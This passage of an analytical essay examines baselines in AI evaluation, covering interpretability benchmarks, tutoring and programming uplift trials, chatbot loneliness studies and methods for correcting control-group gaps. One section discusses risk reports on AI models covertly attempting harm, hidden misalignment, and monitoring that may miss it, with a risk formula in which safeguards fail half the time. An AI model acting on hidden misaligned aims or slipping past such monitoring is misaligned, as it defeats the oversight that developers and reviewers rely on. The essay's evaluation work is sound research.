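The autoencoder did better in one case. A single one of its features, which responded to ungrammatical sentences, exposed errors in a widely used grammar dataset. When the researchers checked a plain probe, it also exposed such errors, but the feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately.

### Steering a model

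Researchers also use features to steer a model. They add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, to try to make it mention a certain concept or avoid a certain behaviour. The simple alternative is to ask for this in the prompt.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts at each of four points inside two Gemma models from Google. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives the average final scores and the scores for detecting the same concepts.

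| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of retraining | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
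| Counting words | 0.914 | |

On this measure, prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder at steering the models. But the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the autoencoder, so only some simple methods beat autoencoders, and only on some tasks.

Counting the words in a text, without using any information from inside the model, detected concepts nearly as well as the linear probe. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the example texts, and word counts can pick up its typical wording. A score of 0.94 on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model being tested.

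### Replies from the defenders

The autoencoder in this comparison may have been too weak a baseline. Wu and colleagues were introducing a rival method, and they acknowledge that the autoencoder's poor scores are partly due to its automatic labels, which tend to describe single words instead of broader ideas. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature produces the wrong concept. Using labelled examples to choose features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering.

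In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled autoencoder features with a different supervised procedure, and their autoencoders came close to the LoRA result on the same benchmark. If LoRA's average of 0.615 is a fair guide, most of the autoencoder's original deficit came from choosing the wrong features, and ReFT-r1's advantage over it largely disappears. Prompting, at 0.894, would still be well ahead. The new procedure also needs supervision, which removes part of what made autoencoders attractive.

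Defenders of autoencoders also argue that these tests leave out what autoencoders do best. A probe can look only for a concept someone has already thought of, while an autoencoder might reveal one that nobody expected, such as a hidden aim. Wu and colleagues accept that their supervised methods require the concepts to be specified in advance. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that plain probes can also lead to unexpected discoveries. In a task on telling AI text from human text, an autoencoder feature revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and running a plain probe over a large collection of other text also pointed to punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that autoencoders make such searches more convenient and can separate several features where a plain probe gives only one.

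### Networks that have learned nothing

Another baseline is an untrained network with the same structure as a language model but random weights. If an interpretability tool appears to find meaningful concepts in this network, its success on a trained model may have little to do with what that model learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from the two kinds of network get similar automatic scores for how understandable they are. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, got a more favourable result on tasks with known answers. Autoencoders trained on a real model with a billion parameters did significantly better on most of these tasks than those trained on a random version of the model. The two findings are compatible because an autoencoder can pick out understandable patterns in the input text,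 which passes through even a random network.

Plain probes, which measure how much information a network's activations retain, were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one. Training therefore accounts for at most about 10 percentage points of the 94%. Autoencoders from both networks also substantially outperformed direct readings of individual activations, which *SAEBench* itself describes as a notably weak baseline. Since an autoencoder can beat that baseline on a random network, beating it on a trained model is poor evidence of insight into the model.

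### Low risk because of limited ability

Because behavioural tests and interpretability are both open to doubt, a developer may argue instead that its models couldn't do serious damage even if they tried. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning harmful actions that their developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These absolute ratings show that risk can rise between model generations even if some safety scores improve.

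Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

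The reason for a low rating matters because risk is roughly a product:

risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm × chance that it is capable of succeeding × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

With invented values of 2%, 0.1% and 50%, the risk is one in 100,000. If the next model's chance of succeeding rises from 0.1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes one in 200, or 500 times as high. The original rating would have been correct, but the safeguards failed half the time all along, so anyone who took the rating as proof that they worked would have had no warning of the increase.

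Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later makes claims about mitigating harm. It also uses earlier models as a baseline, arguing that experience with them makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

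Evidence of limited ability is also getting harder to collect. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success.

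The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

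Comparisons with earlier models lack a fixed baseline. A threshold of this kind provides one, but companies can revise it. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Such updates may have good reasons, but if a model stays below a new threshold, readers also need to know whether it would have stayed below the old one.

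## People working without AI as the baseline

A model that scores well by itself may help the people who use it a great deal or hardly at all. To find out, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it:

uplift = result of people with AI − result of people without AI

The second group is the trial's no-AI arm. Its members might have no help, or they might have a search engine, a textbook or a teacher. The more help they have, the smaller the measured uplift from AI will be. Giving them little help therefore makes a teaching or programming tool look more useful, and makes a model look more dangerous in a trial of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

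### One trial with a weak and a strong baseline

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI tutoring with two baselines in *StudentBench*. They recruited 2,383 people to practise for part of the GRE, an admissions exam for American graduate schools. Everyone took a test, spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, and took a second test of the same kind an hour later. During that hour, some chatted by text with one of 13 AI tutors, some had a video call with an expert human tutor, and the rest watched educational videos unrelated to the exam.

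Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), which is one or two extra correct answers out of 27. They rose by 0.58 points less with AI tutoring than with human tutoring (90% interval 2.18 less to 1.03 more). The two baselines therefore differed by about 6.7 points, slightly more than the AI tutors' advantage over the videos.

Northcutt and colleagues call the AI and human tutors statistically equivalent, by which they mean that any difference is probably smaller than 4.09 points. That margin is generous, because an AI tutor could provide only 40% of the human tutors' benefit and still fall within it. The interval they found is narrower, and at its worst end the AI tutors provided about a third less benefit than the human tutors. But the calculation had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, so the interval's width was estimated from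 very little independent information. The result held for the mathematical part of the exam but not the verbal part.

Most candidates with a free hour would work through a preparation book, and neither baseline matches that. If an hour with a book raised scores by 4 points more than the videos did (an invented figure), the AI tutors' advantage over the book would be about 2 points.

Northcutt and colleagues claim that one AI tutor in the trial matched human tutors at 1/918 of the cost per percentage point gained ($0.0052 against $4.81). At the $75 an hour they assume for a human tutor, $4.81 a point implies a gain of 15.6 points. Human tutoring added only about 6.7 points to what students gained with the videos, so the other 9 or so seem to have come from practice and reviewing mistakes. The cost per point is therefore based on students' whole before-and-after gain. By a rough calculation,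 counting only the points that tutoring added would lower the ratio from 918 to about 670, which would still leave the AI tutor extremely cheap.

### Written hints and human tutors

Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran a similar comparison with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). When pupils got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a written hint prepared for that mistake. Others chatted with a human tutor, who either wrote the messages unaided or used LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to draft them.

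| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Tutor with LearnLM | Lead over hint | Lead over human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 27.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 8.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 10.0 points | 5.5 points |

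The largest lead, 27.6 points, was over the weaker baseline, the hint, and on the easiest outcome. Pupils were answering the same question again just after discussing it with someone. Their performance on the next topic is a better test of what they had learned, and the lead over the hint on that measure was 10 points.

The last column shows how much AI improved the tutors' own work, which is often what people want to know. It doesn't compare AI with human teachers, because a tutor read every message that LearnLM drafted and changed or rewrote about a quarter of them. Under the study's statistical model, the effect on the next topic had a 95% probability of lying between −1.4 and 12.4 points (the 95% credible interval) and a 93.6% probability of being above zero. This is encouraging but not conclusive.

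A third kind of no-AI control group uses ordinary teaching software, so both groups work at a computer. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* found four such studies in secondary-school physics, all comparing software that adapts to the pupil with software that doesn't. Only one reported a significant gain, of about 0.6 standard deviations, and its control group studied online in the conventional way. One of the other three compared two versions of the same program that differed only in whether they adjusted the number of steps to what the pupil already knew. This is a much stricter test, but with 72 pupils, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about two thirds of a standard deviation.

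### A chatbot and eighteen hours of extra lessons

A World Bank trial in Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), had a much weaker no-AI arm. The researchers invited first-year pupils at nine senior secondary schools in Benin City to join an after-school English programme, and selected participants by lottery from those who were interested. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot while a teacher kept them on task. Those not selected had their normal lessons and nothing after school.

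Pupils who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test (95% interval roughly 0.18 to 0.44). This is good evidence that the programme was better than no programme. But besides the chatbot, the winners got up to 18 hours of additional English practice, a teacher's supervision and time on a computer. To isolate the chatbot's contribution, the trial would have needed a third group that attended the same sessions with the same teachers but used exercise books or older software. De Simone and colleagues mention an after-school programme in India that used adaptive software without a language model and raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. That programme lasted four and a half months, so the two are hard to compare, but extra sessions with older software can evidently help too.

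The final test also favoured the winners because it included questions on AI and digital skills, which the control group had not studied after school. On the schools' English exam, the effect was 0.21 (roughly 0.07 to 0.34). This is probably the fairest figure, because the exam covered the whole year and the schools ran it themselves.

Many pupils also never took the final test. 64% of those who won a place took it, compared with 50% of those who lost. If the weakest pupils who won a place skipped the test, the effect would look too large. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it remained positive.

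De Simone and colleagues describe the gain as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The trial did not compare the chatbot with school, because every pupil attended school and the chatbot sessions were extra. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that the chatbot teaches far faster than a school does. For a stronger baseline, De Simone and colleagues point to a Harvard study by Kestin and colleagues, in which the AI replaced teaching instead of adding to it. Undergraduates who used an AI tutor at home outperformed those who had only active-learning classes.

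### Experienced developers without AI

The best-known uplift trial in programming found that AI made people slower. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could search the web but couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. METR paid them $150 an hour.

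The outcome was

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

In METR's study of 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The 19% slowdown depends on an adjustment to the baseline. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were also slightly harder. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to correct for the difference.

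The no-AI baseline in this trial was about as strong as one can get, because these developers resembled the maintainers who had fixed METR's own code far faster than outside contractors. AI seemed to slow them down most on the kinds of task they knew best, but one developer who was using Git hooks for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Earlier trials found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster, but those developers did tasks invented for the experiment, in code they had not spent years on. These results could all be correct. A company whose staff know their code well should expect less from AI than one whose newly hired team is working on unfamiliar code.

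The sample of sixteen developers is also small. In one analysis, the only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Another developer later told METR that they had understated their experience, and including their tasks in that group reduced the speed-up to about zero.

AI may have benefits other than speed. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and some said working with AI took less effort.

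### Controls who use AI anyway

A no-AI arm becomes contaminated when its members use AI in spite of the rules. If AI helps everybody equally, then

measured uplift = true uplift × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using it in the no-AI arm)

Suppose AI saves an hour on a task, and in a trial 90% of the AI group and 40% of the no-AI group use it. The trial will show an average saving of half an hour.

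METR recorded developers' screens to check whether they used AI on tasks where it wasn't allowed. It found AI use in 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings it examined, and at least one of these cases looked accidental. Such a low rate can't have changed the result much. Using AI on no-AI tasks also shrinks the measured effect towards zero, so it could not have turned a speed-up into a slowdown.

In Nigeria, some teachers were unwilling to turn control pupils away, particularly in the first weeks, and the two groups met at school every day. De Simone and colleagues therefore conclude that their estimate is conservative. Contamination does lower the estimate, but the 18 hours of extra lessons inflate it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

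People in a no-AI group may get some help from AI even when they follow the rules. Becker and colleagues let their no-AI group use search engines, but noted that some of these use AI behind the scenes. As search engines use more AI, a group with "only the internet" becomes a stronger baseline even if the trial's rules stay the same.

AI use can also weaken the no-AI baseline. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that developers who rely on AI for a long time become worse at working without it. If a developer needs 100 minutes for a task alone and 80 with AI, the saving is 20%. If two years later the same developer still needs 80 minutes with AI but 125 without it, the saving has risen to 36%, even though the developer works no faster with AI.

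A trial with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students suggests this concern is reasonable. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, improved practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam. All these results use the same no-AI comparison group, so whether the first tutor helped or harmed students depends on whether one measures what they can do with AI or what they have learned.

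### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers had started using AI agents, which can carry out a whole programming task by themselves. In its February update, METR (2026) reported the following changes in how long tasks took.

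| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR could no longer get a representative sample of work done without AI, so it calls these figures an unreliable signal that AI had stopped slowing developers down and perhaps begun to speed them up. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

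This selection probably hides part of the uplift, because the trial is missing the people and tasks that AI helps most, or at least those that developers expect it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have made working without AI less attractive. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but regards the data as very weak evidence of how much larger.

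*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to estimate how much selection might have lowered the measured speed-up. METR's data imply an overall speed-up of about 6%. Giving more weight to the kinds of task and developer likely to be missing raised it to about 20%. The analyst chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, so the 20% figure shows how large the effect might be and is not a best guess. It is also extrapolated from people who agreed to take part, so it gives little evidence about those who would never consider working without AI.

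Timing the work has also become harder. A developer who starts an agent on one task and does something else while it runs may not know how many minutes to report.

METR is considering several new designs. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would volunteer. METR could also set the tasks itself, which would solve the same problem but lose the realism that made the first trial valuable. Short, intensive and better-paid experiments look more promising, because people who would refuse to work without AI for several months may accept a few days. However, such short experiments would not show what happens as people learn to use a tool or as their other skills fade.

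A survey avoids the problem because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI. It asked about value because speed can be misleading when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour that would have taken days by hand. Comparing those times suggests an enormous saving, but without AI the researcher might never have built the display, and it may not be worth days of work.

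The baseline in such a survey is the respondents' guess about what they would have achieved without AI. The developers in METR's first trial had to make a similar guess about work they had just finished, and they were off by 39 minutes on a 100-minute task.

### Chatbots and loneliness

The lack of a no-AI group weakens claims of harm as much as claims of benefit. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI studied how four weeks of chatbot use affected people's loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and contact with other people. They randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, but had no group without a chatbot. They reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end, but that longer daily use could reinforce bad outcomes such as less socialising. News outlets focused on the second finding.

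Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the fall in loneliness is a before-and-after change, like the 51% reduction in depression that Dartmouth reported for Therabot. Without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the trial can't show how much of the change the chatbot caused.

The claim of harm has a different baseline: people in the same trial who used the chatbot less. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it. Someone who felt lonely or was having a bad month might well have talked to it more, in which case loneliness would have caused the heavy use. The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and one given at the start can't capture a friendship that ends in the second week. Analysing each person's change in loneliness, instead of their final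 score, wouldn't solve these problems.

Low use also makes a large effect less plausible. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The associations were also small. These findings don't show that chatbots are safe, since four weeks is too short for a lasting dependence to develop, and people who use a chatbot for hours a day may respond differently. But if the lack of a random comparison is a reason to reject the claim of harm, it is also a reason to reject the fall in loneliness as evidence of benefit.

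The trial's randomised comparisons answer narrower questions. Comparing personal with impersonal conversations can show whether the topic matters, but both groups were talking to a chatbot. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use. To test whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would otherwise be, they would need a group that does something else with the time. A waiting list would be a poor choice, because people waiting for an AI companion may put off looking for company elsewhere. A phone call with a volunteer would be a strong baseline, and five minutes of writing in a diary would be a weaker one. Contamination would be a problem in any of these trials, as it was in the Limbic Care trial.

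### Uplift in dangerous tasks

Governments and AI developers worry that a model might help someone with little training cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. Uplift studies investigate this by giving one group of volunteers access to a model and comparing them with a group without access. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that require some of the same skills, or write plans that experts grade. Becker and colleagues, who surveyed research on AI's effects up to mid-2025, describe the results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as mixed.

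The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that an AI system adds to what is already possible with existing tools. If a library book contains the same information, a model that repeats it adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming. The control group should therefore have whatever a real attacker would have without the model, including web search if the group with the model can use it.

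| Control group may use | Control group succeeds | Group with new model succeeds | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| Web search | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Web search and an older public model | 27% | 30% | 3 points | 1.1 |

The claim that the model "makes people six times as likely to succeed" is true of the first row, but 15 points of that row's 25-point gain come from web search, which anyone can already use. Comparing a model with people who have no help therefore overstates its danger, just as comparing a therapy with a waiting list overstates its benefit.

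The opposite error, understating uplift, is at least as serious here. A developer that wants to release a model has reason to prefer the last row, and a contaminated control group would make the model look safer still. Small studies also tend to find no significant effect. With 50 people in each group, an uplift from 20% to 30% would have a 95% interval from about −7 to 27 points. The developer could report "no statistically significant uplift" even though the data are consistent with a model that more than doubles the success rate. People may treat that result as permission to release the model, whereas a medicine with a similar trial result usually doesn't reach patients.

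Volunteers may also be a poor stand-in for attackers, because they have limited time and no particular wish to succeed, while a determined group could work on a project for months. Extra time might help the control group catch up, or it might help the group with AI get more out of the model, so it is hard to say whether using volunteers overstates or understates the uplift.

### A baseline that moves

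The meaning of "existing tools" changes every time a company releases a model. The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, describes uplift studies as comparing AI with a "status quo", such as an internet search. It gives no date for the status quo, so this baseline can include stronger tools every year. The omission isn't evidence of a policy, because uplift studies are outside the document's scope and it refers readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND.

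Suppose a developer will withhold any model that raises novices' success at some dangerous task by at least 5 percentage points compared with the last model it released. The numbers are again invented.

| Tools available | Success rate | Increase over last release | Increase over starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 10% | | |
| First model | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second model | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
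| Third model | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth model | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth model | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every release passes, and the success rate triples. Measured from the starting point, the second model would already have failed.

Small steps are also hard to detect. A study would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 14%, but only about 60 in each group for the rise from 10% to 30%. A developer that runs a modest study of each new model could honestly find no significant uplift five times in a row.

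The same thing can happen between companies. If two of them have equally capable models and one releases first, the second can say, perhaps correctly, that its model adds nothing to what the public already has. But if each company expects the other to go first, both can justify preparing a release that neither would otherwise have considered acceptable.

One remedy is to compare every model with the tools people had in a fixed year, such as 2021. Small increases from one model to the next then add up instead of disappearing, and results can be compared across years and companies. A fixed baseline also removes a bad incentive, because under a moving baseline each risky release makes the next one look safer.

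The argument against using a fixed year as the baseline is that it stops reflecting the choice a developer faces. If anyone can already download a model with a dangerous ability, withholding another model with the same ability will not restore the conditions of 2021. Uplift measured from that year would be large for every new model, even one that adds nothing to what is already available, so it could not help a developer decide which to release. Defences also change. If laboratory suppliers now screen suspicious orders better, for example, an attack might be harder than it was in 2021 even though information is easier to find.

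The conditions of a fixed year are also hard to reproduce. Researchers can ban chatbots from the control group, but they can't easily give its members the search engine of 2021, or recruit people who have never learned anything from AI. METR's trouble finding developers who would work without AI suggests that the problem will grow. Researchers could reuse the results of a control group from an earlier study, but then they would not be assigning people to the two groups at random, and the groups might differ in skill or motivation.

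The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding about one release needs to know what it would add to the tools people already have. A government deciding whether a series of releases has gone too far needs to know how much they have added in total since some fixed date. Readers could calculate both if researchers published each group's success rate, the date of the study, and a list of the tools each group could use.

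## How a reviewer can discount a claim

A reviewer who doubts a baseline can seldom repeat the study with a better one, but can sometimes correct the published figure by estimating the baseline gap and subtracting it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the baseline that the study used.
2. Name the baseline that the decision needs.
3. Estimate the gap between them.
4. Subtract the gap from the reported effect.
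5. Widen the uncertainty, because the gap is itself an estimate and may not fit this case.

Panels that write medical guidelines already have a routine for the first two steps. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) ask panels to specify the population, treatment, comparison and outcome of interest, and then to look for mismatches with each study. Panels compare their question with what the researchers did, which may differ from what they planned. If the protocol specified good usual care but the clinics provided almost none, the baseline to write down is almost no care.

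In the second step, the relevant comparison depends on who is deciding. A health service considering a therapy chatbot might need a comparison with visits to a family doctor, while someone choosing an app for themselves might need a comparison with the general-purpose chatbot already on their phone.

### Estimating the gap with a network meta-analysis

Few trials compare one control condition with another, so reviewers usually take the gap from a network meta-analysis like those used to study waitlists. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, explain the method with trials of dietary advice. Suppose some trials compare dietitians with doctors and others compare dietitians with nurses, but none compares doctors with nurses. Then

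doctors' advantage over nurses = dietitians' advantage over nurses − dietitians' advantage over doctors

If dietitians' patients lose 5 kg more than nurses' patients and 3 kg more than doctors' patients (invented figures), doctors' patients should lose 2 kg more than nurses' patients. The 2 kg estimate carries the uncertainty of both other estimates, because their variances add. An estimate's variance is the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. If the 5 kg and 3 kg estimates each have a standard error of 1 kg, the 2 kg estimate has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 kg, and its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8 kg.

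Subtracting one advantage from another preserves the randomisation within each trial. Pooling all the doctors' patients and all the nurses' patients and comparing the two averages would be simpler, but Chaimani and colleagues warn against this because nobody assigned patients to trials at random.

A reviewer can estimate the gap between two controls by comparing how the same therapy performed against each. National Elf Service's *It's all in the control group* lists the results of the 2014 network meta-analysis behind the claim that waiting lists do harm. Cognitive behavioural therapy multiplied the odds of responding by 6.26 compared with a waitlist, by 2.36 compared with no treatment and by 1.65 compared with a psychological placebo. Because these are odds ratios, the reviewer divides them rather than subtracting. Dividing 6.26 by 2.36 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7 for no treatment over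 a waitlist, close to the 2.9 from the full network.

When some trials compare two conditions directly, researchers average the direct and indirect estimates in the network, giving more weight to the more precise one. They can also check whether the two agree. Michopoulos and colleagues found no significant disagreement in their network of control conditions (p = 0.44), but such a test can miss real disagreement, and two estimates with the same bias would still agree.

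### The assumption that the trials are otherwise alike

The subtraction is valid only if the two sets of trials are similar, on average, in everything else that affects the size of the advantage. Chaimani and colleagues call this transitivity. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in the trials against doctors but monthly in the trials against nurses, "dietitian" would refer to two different treatments and the 2 kg figure would mean little. A reviewer can check this by imagining a single trial of every option in the network. If some patients could not sensibly receive some of the options, the network is unsound.

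Trials of treatments for depressed children and teenagers show how much control groups can differ. Stringaris, Burman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?*, examined 92 trials of medication or psychotherapy. The medication trials had more severely depressed participants, a larger share of boys, and an average of 36 sites, compared with 3 for psychotherapy. Participants given a placebo pill improved by 1.9 standard deviations, and those in the psychotherapy control groups by 0.6. If a drug and a therapy each beat their control by 0.3, they would look equally good, yet the drug's patients would have improved by 2.2 and the therapy's by 0.9. Some of that difference probably comes from who joined the trials and how the researchers ran them, so it would be equally wrong to conclude that the drug is much better.

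Nobody can prove that a network meets the requirement. *The development of network meta-analysis* (James Lind Library) notes that no statistical test can determine whether it does, and that even the response to placebos has changed over time. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, 2024) makes a similar point about the underlying assumption, and adds that wide variation between trials makes indirect comparisons less accurate even when the assumption holds.

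### A worked correction for a waitlist trial

In this invented example, a trial tests a therapy for depression against a waitlist and reports an effect size of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.15, which is typical for a little under 100 people in each group. A health service wants to know how the therapy compares with usual care.

The reviewer takes the gap between waitlists and usual care, 0.29 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.45), from the network in *Psychotherapies for depression*, which combined 331 trials with 34,285 patients. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the gap's standard error is 0.31 ÷ 3.92, or 0.079. The calculation is

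corrected effect = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51

standard error = √(0.15² + 0.079²) = 0.17

This assumes that the average gap applies to this trial. Gaps differ between settings, so the reviewer can add a between-trial standard deviation, which describes how much true results vary from one trial to another. With an assumed value of 0.3, the standard error becomes √(0.15² + 0.079² + 0.3²), or 0.34.

| Illustration | Effect size | Standard error | 95% interval |
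|---|---|---|---|
| As reported, against a waitlist | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.51 to 1.09 |
| After subtracting the gap | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.18 to 0.84 |
| Allowing for variation between trials | 0.51 | 0.34 | −0.17 to 1.19 |

The best estimate is still a medium effect, which looks plausible because the therapies in the network beat usual care by 0.32 to 0.81. But once the reviewer allows for variation between trials, the interval includes zero, so the waitlist trial no longer shows that this therapy is better than usual care.

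That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 0.3, which contributes about three quarters of the final variance. The value is reasonable because the between-trial standard deviation ranged from 0.05 to 0.60 in the eight networks that Caldwell and colleagues built for their wider review of school programmes. A larger waitlist trial would hardly help, since the interval would run from −0.10 to 1.12 even with unlimited participants. A new trial against usual care, with the same number of people as the original, would have an interval of about 0.3 either side of its result and wouldn't need a correction.

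### Why the same gap may not fit a chatbot

The 0.29 figure comes largely from trials of therapies with human support, so it may not be the right amount to subtract from the result of every chatbot trial with a waitlist. Someone waiting for a therapist may put off other efforts to get better, but someone waiting for an app can download a different one right away, so the gap for chatbots could be smaller. It could also be larger if usual care comes to include other chatbots that work.

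The units may not match either, because Therabot's effect sizes came from odds ratios rather than average scores. A reviewer could convert the gap into points on the depression questionnaire, but the result depends on the standard deviation of the scores. With a standard deviation of 4, the gap would be 1.2 points, about a third of Therabot's 3.5-point advantage after four weeks. With 6, it would be 1.7 points, or about half.

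Even in psychotherapy, the gap between waitlist and usual-care comparisons varies. In Munder and colleagues' data, it was 0.05 when usual care included no documented treatment and 0.36 when it included some. The invented therapy's 0.80 would shrink to 0.75 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. ME/CFS Skeptic quotes effects of 0.93 to 0.95 for both waitlists and usual care in *Control condition design and implementation features in controlled trials*, a forum discussion of a 2014 meta-analysis. Those figures imply almost no gap. For chatbots, Sohn and colleagues' comparison of control types was inconclusive.

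More trials don't necessarily solve this. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026) argues that extra trials can make an average less informative if they involve different populations, treatments or control conditions. A gap estimated from ten trials similar to the one under review may be more useful than one estimated from three hundred dissimilar trials, although its interval will be wider.

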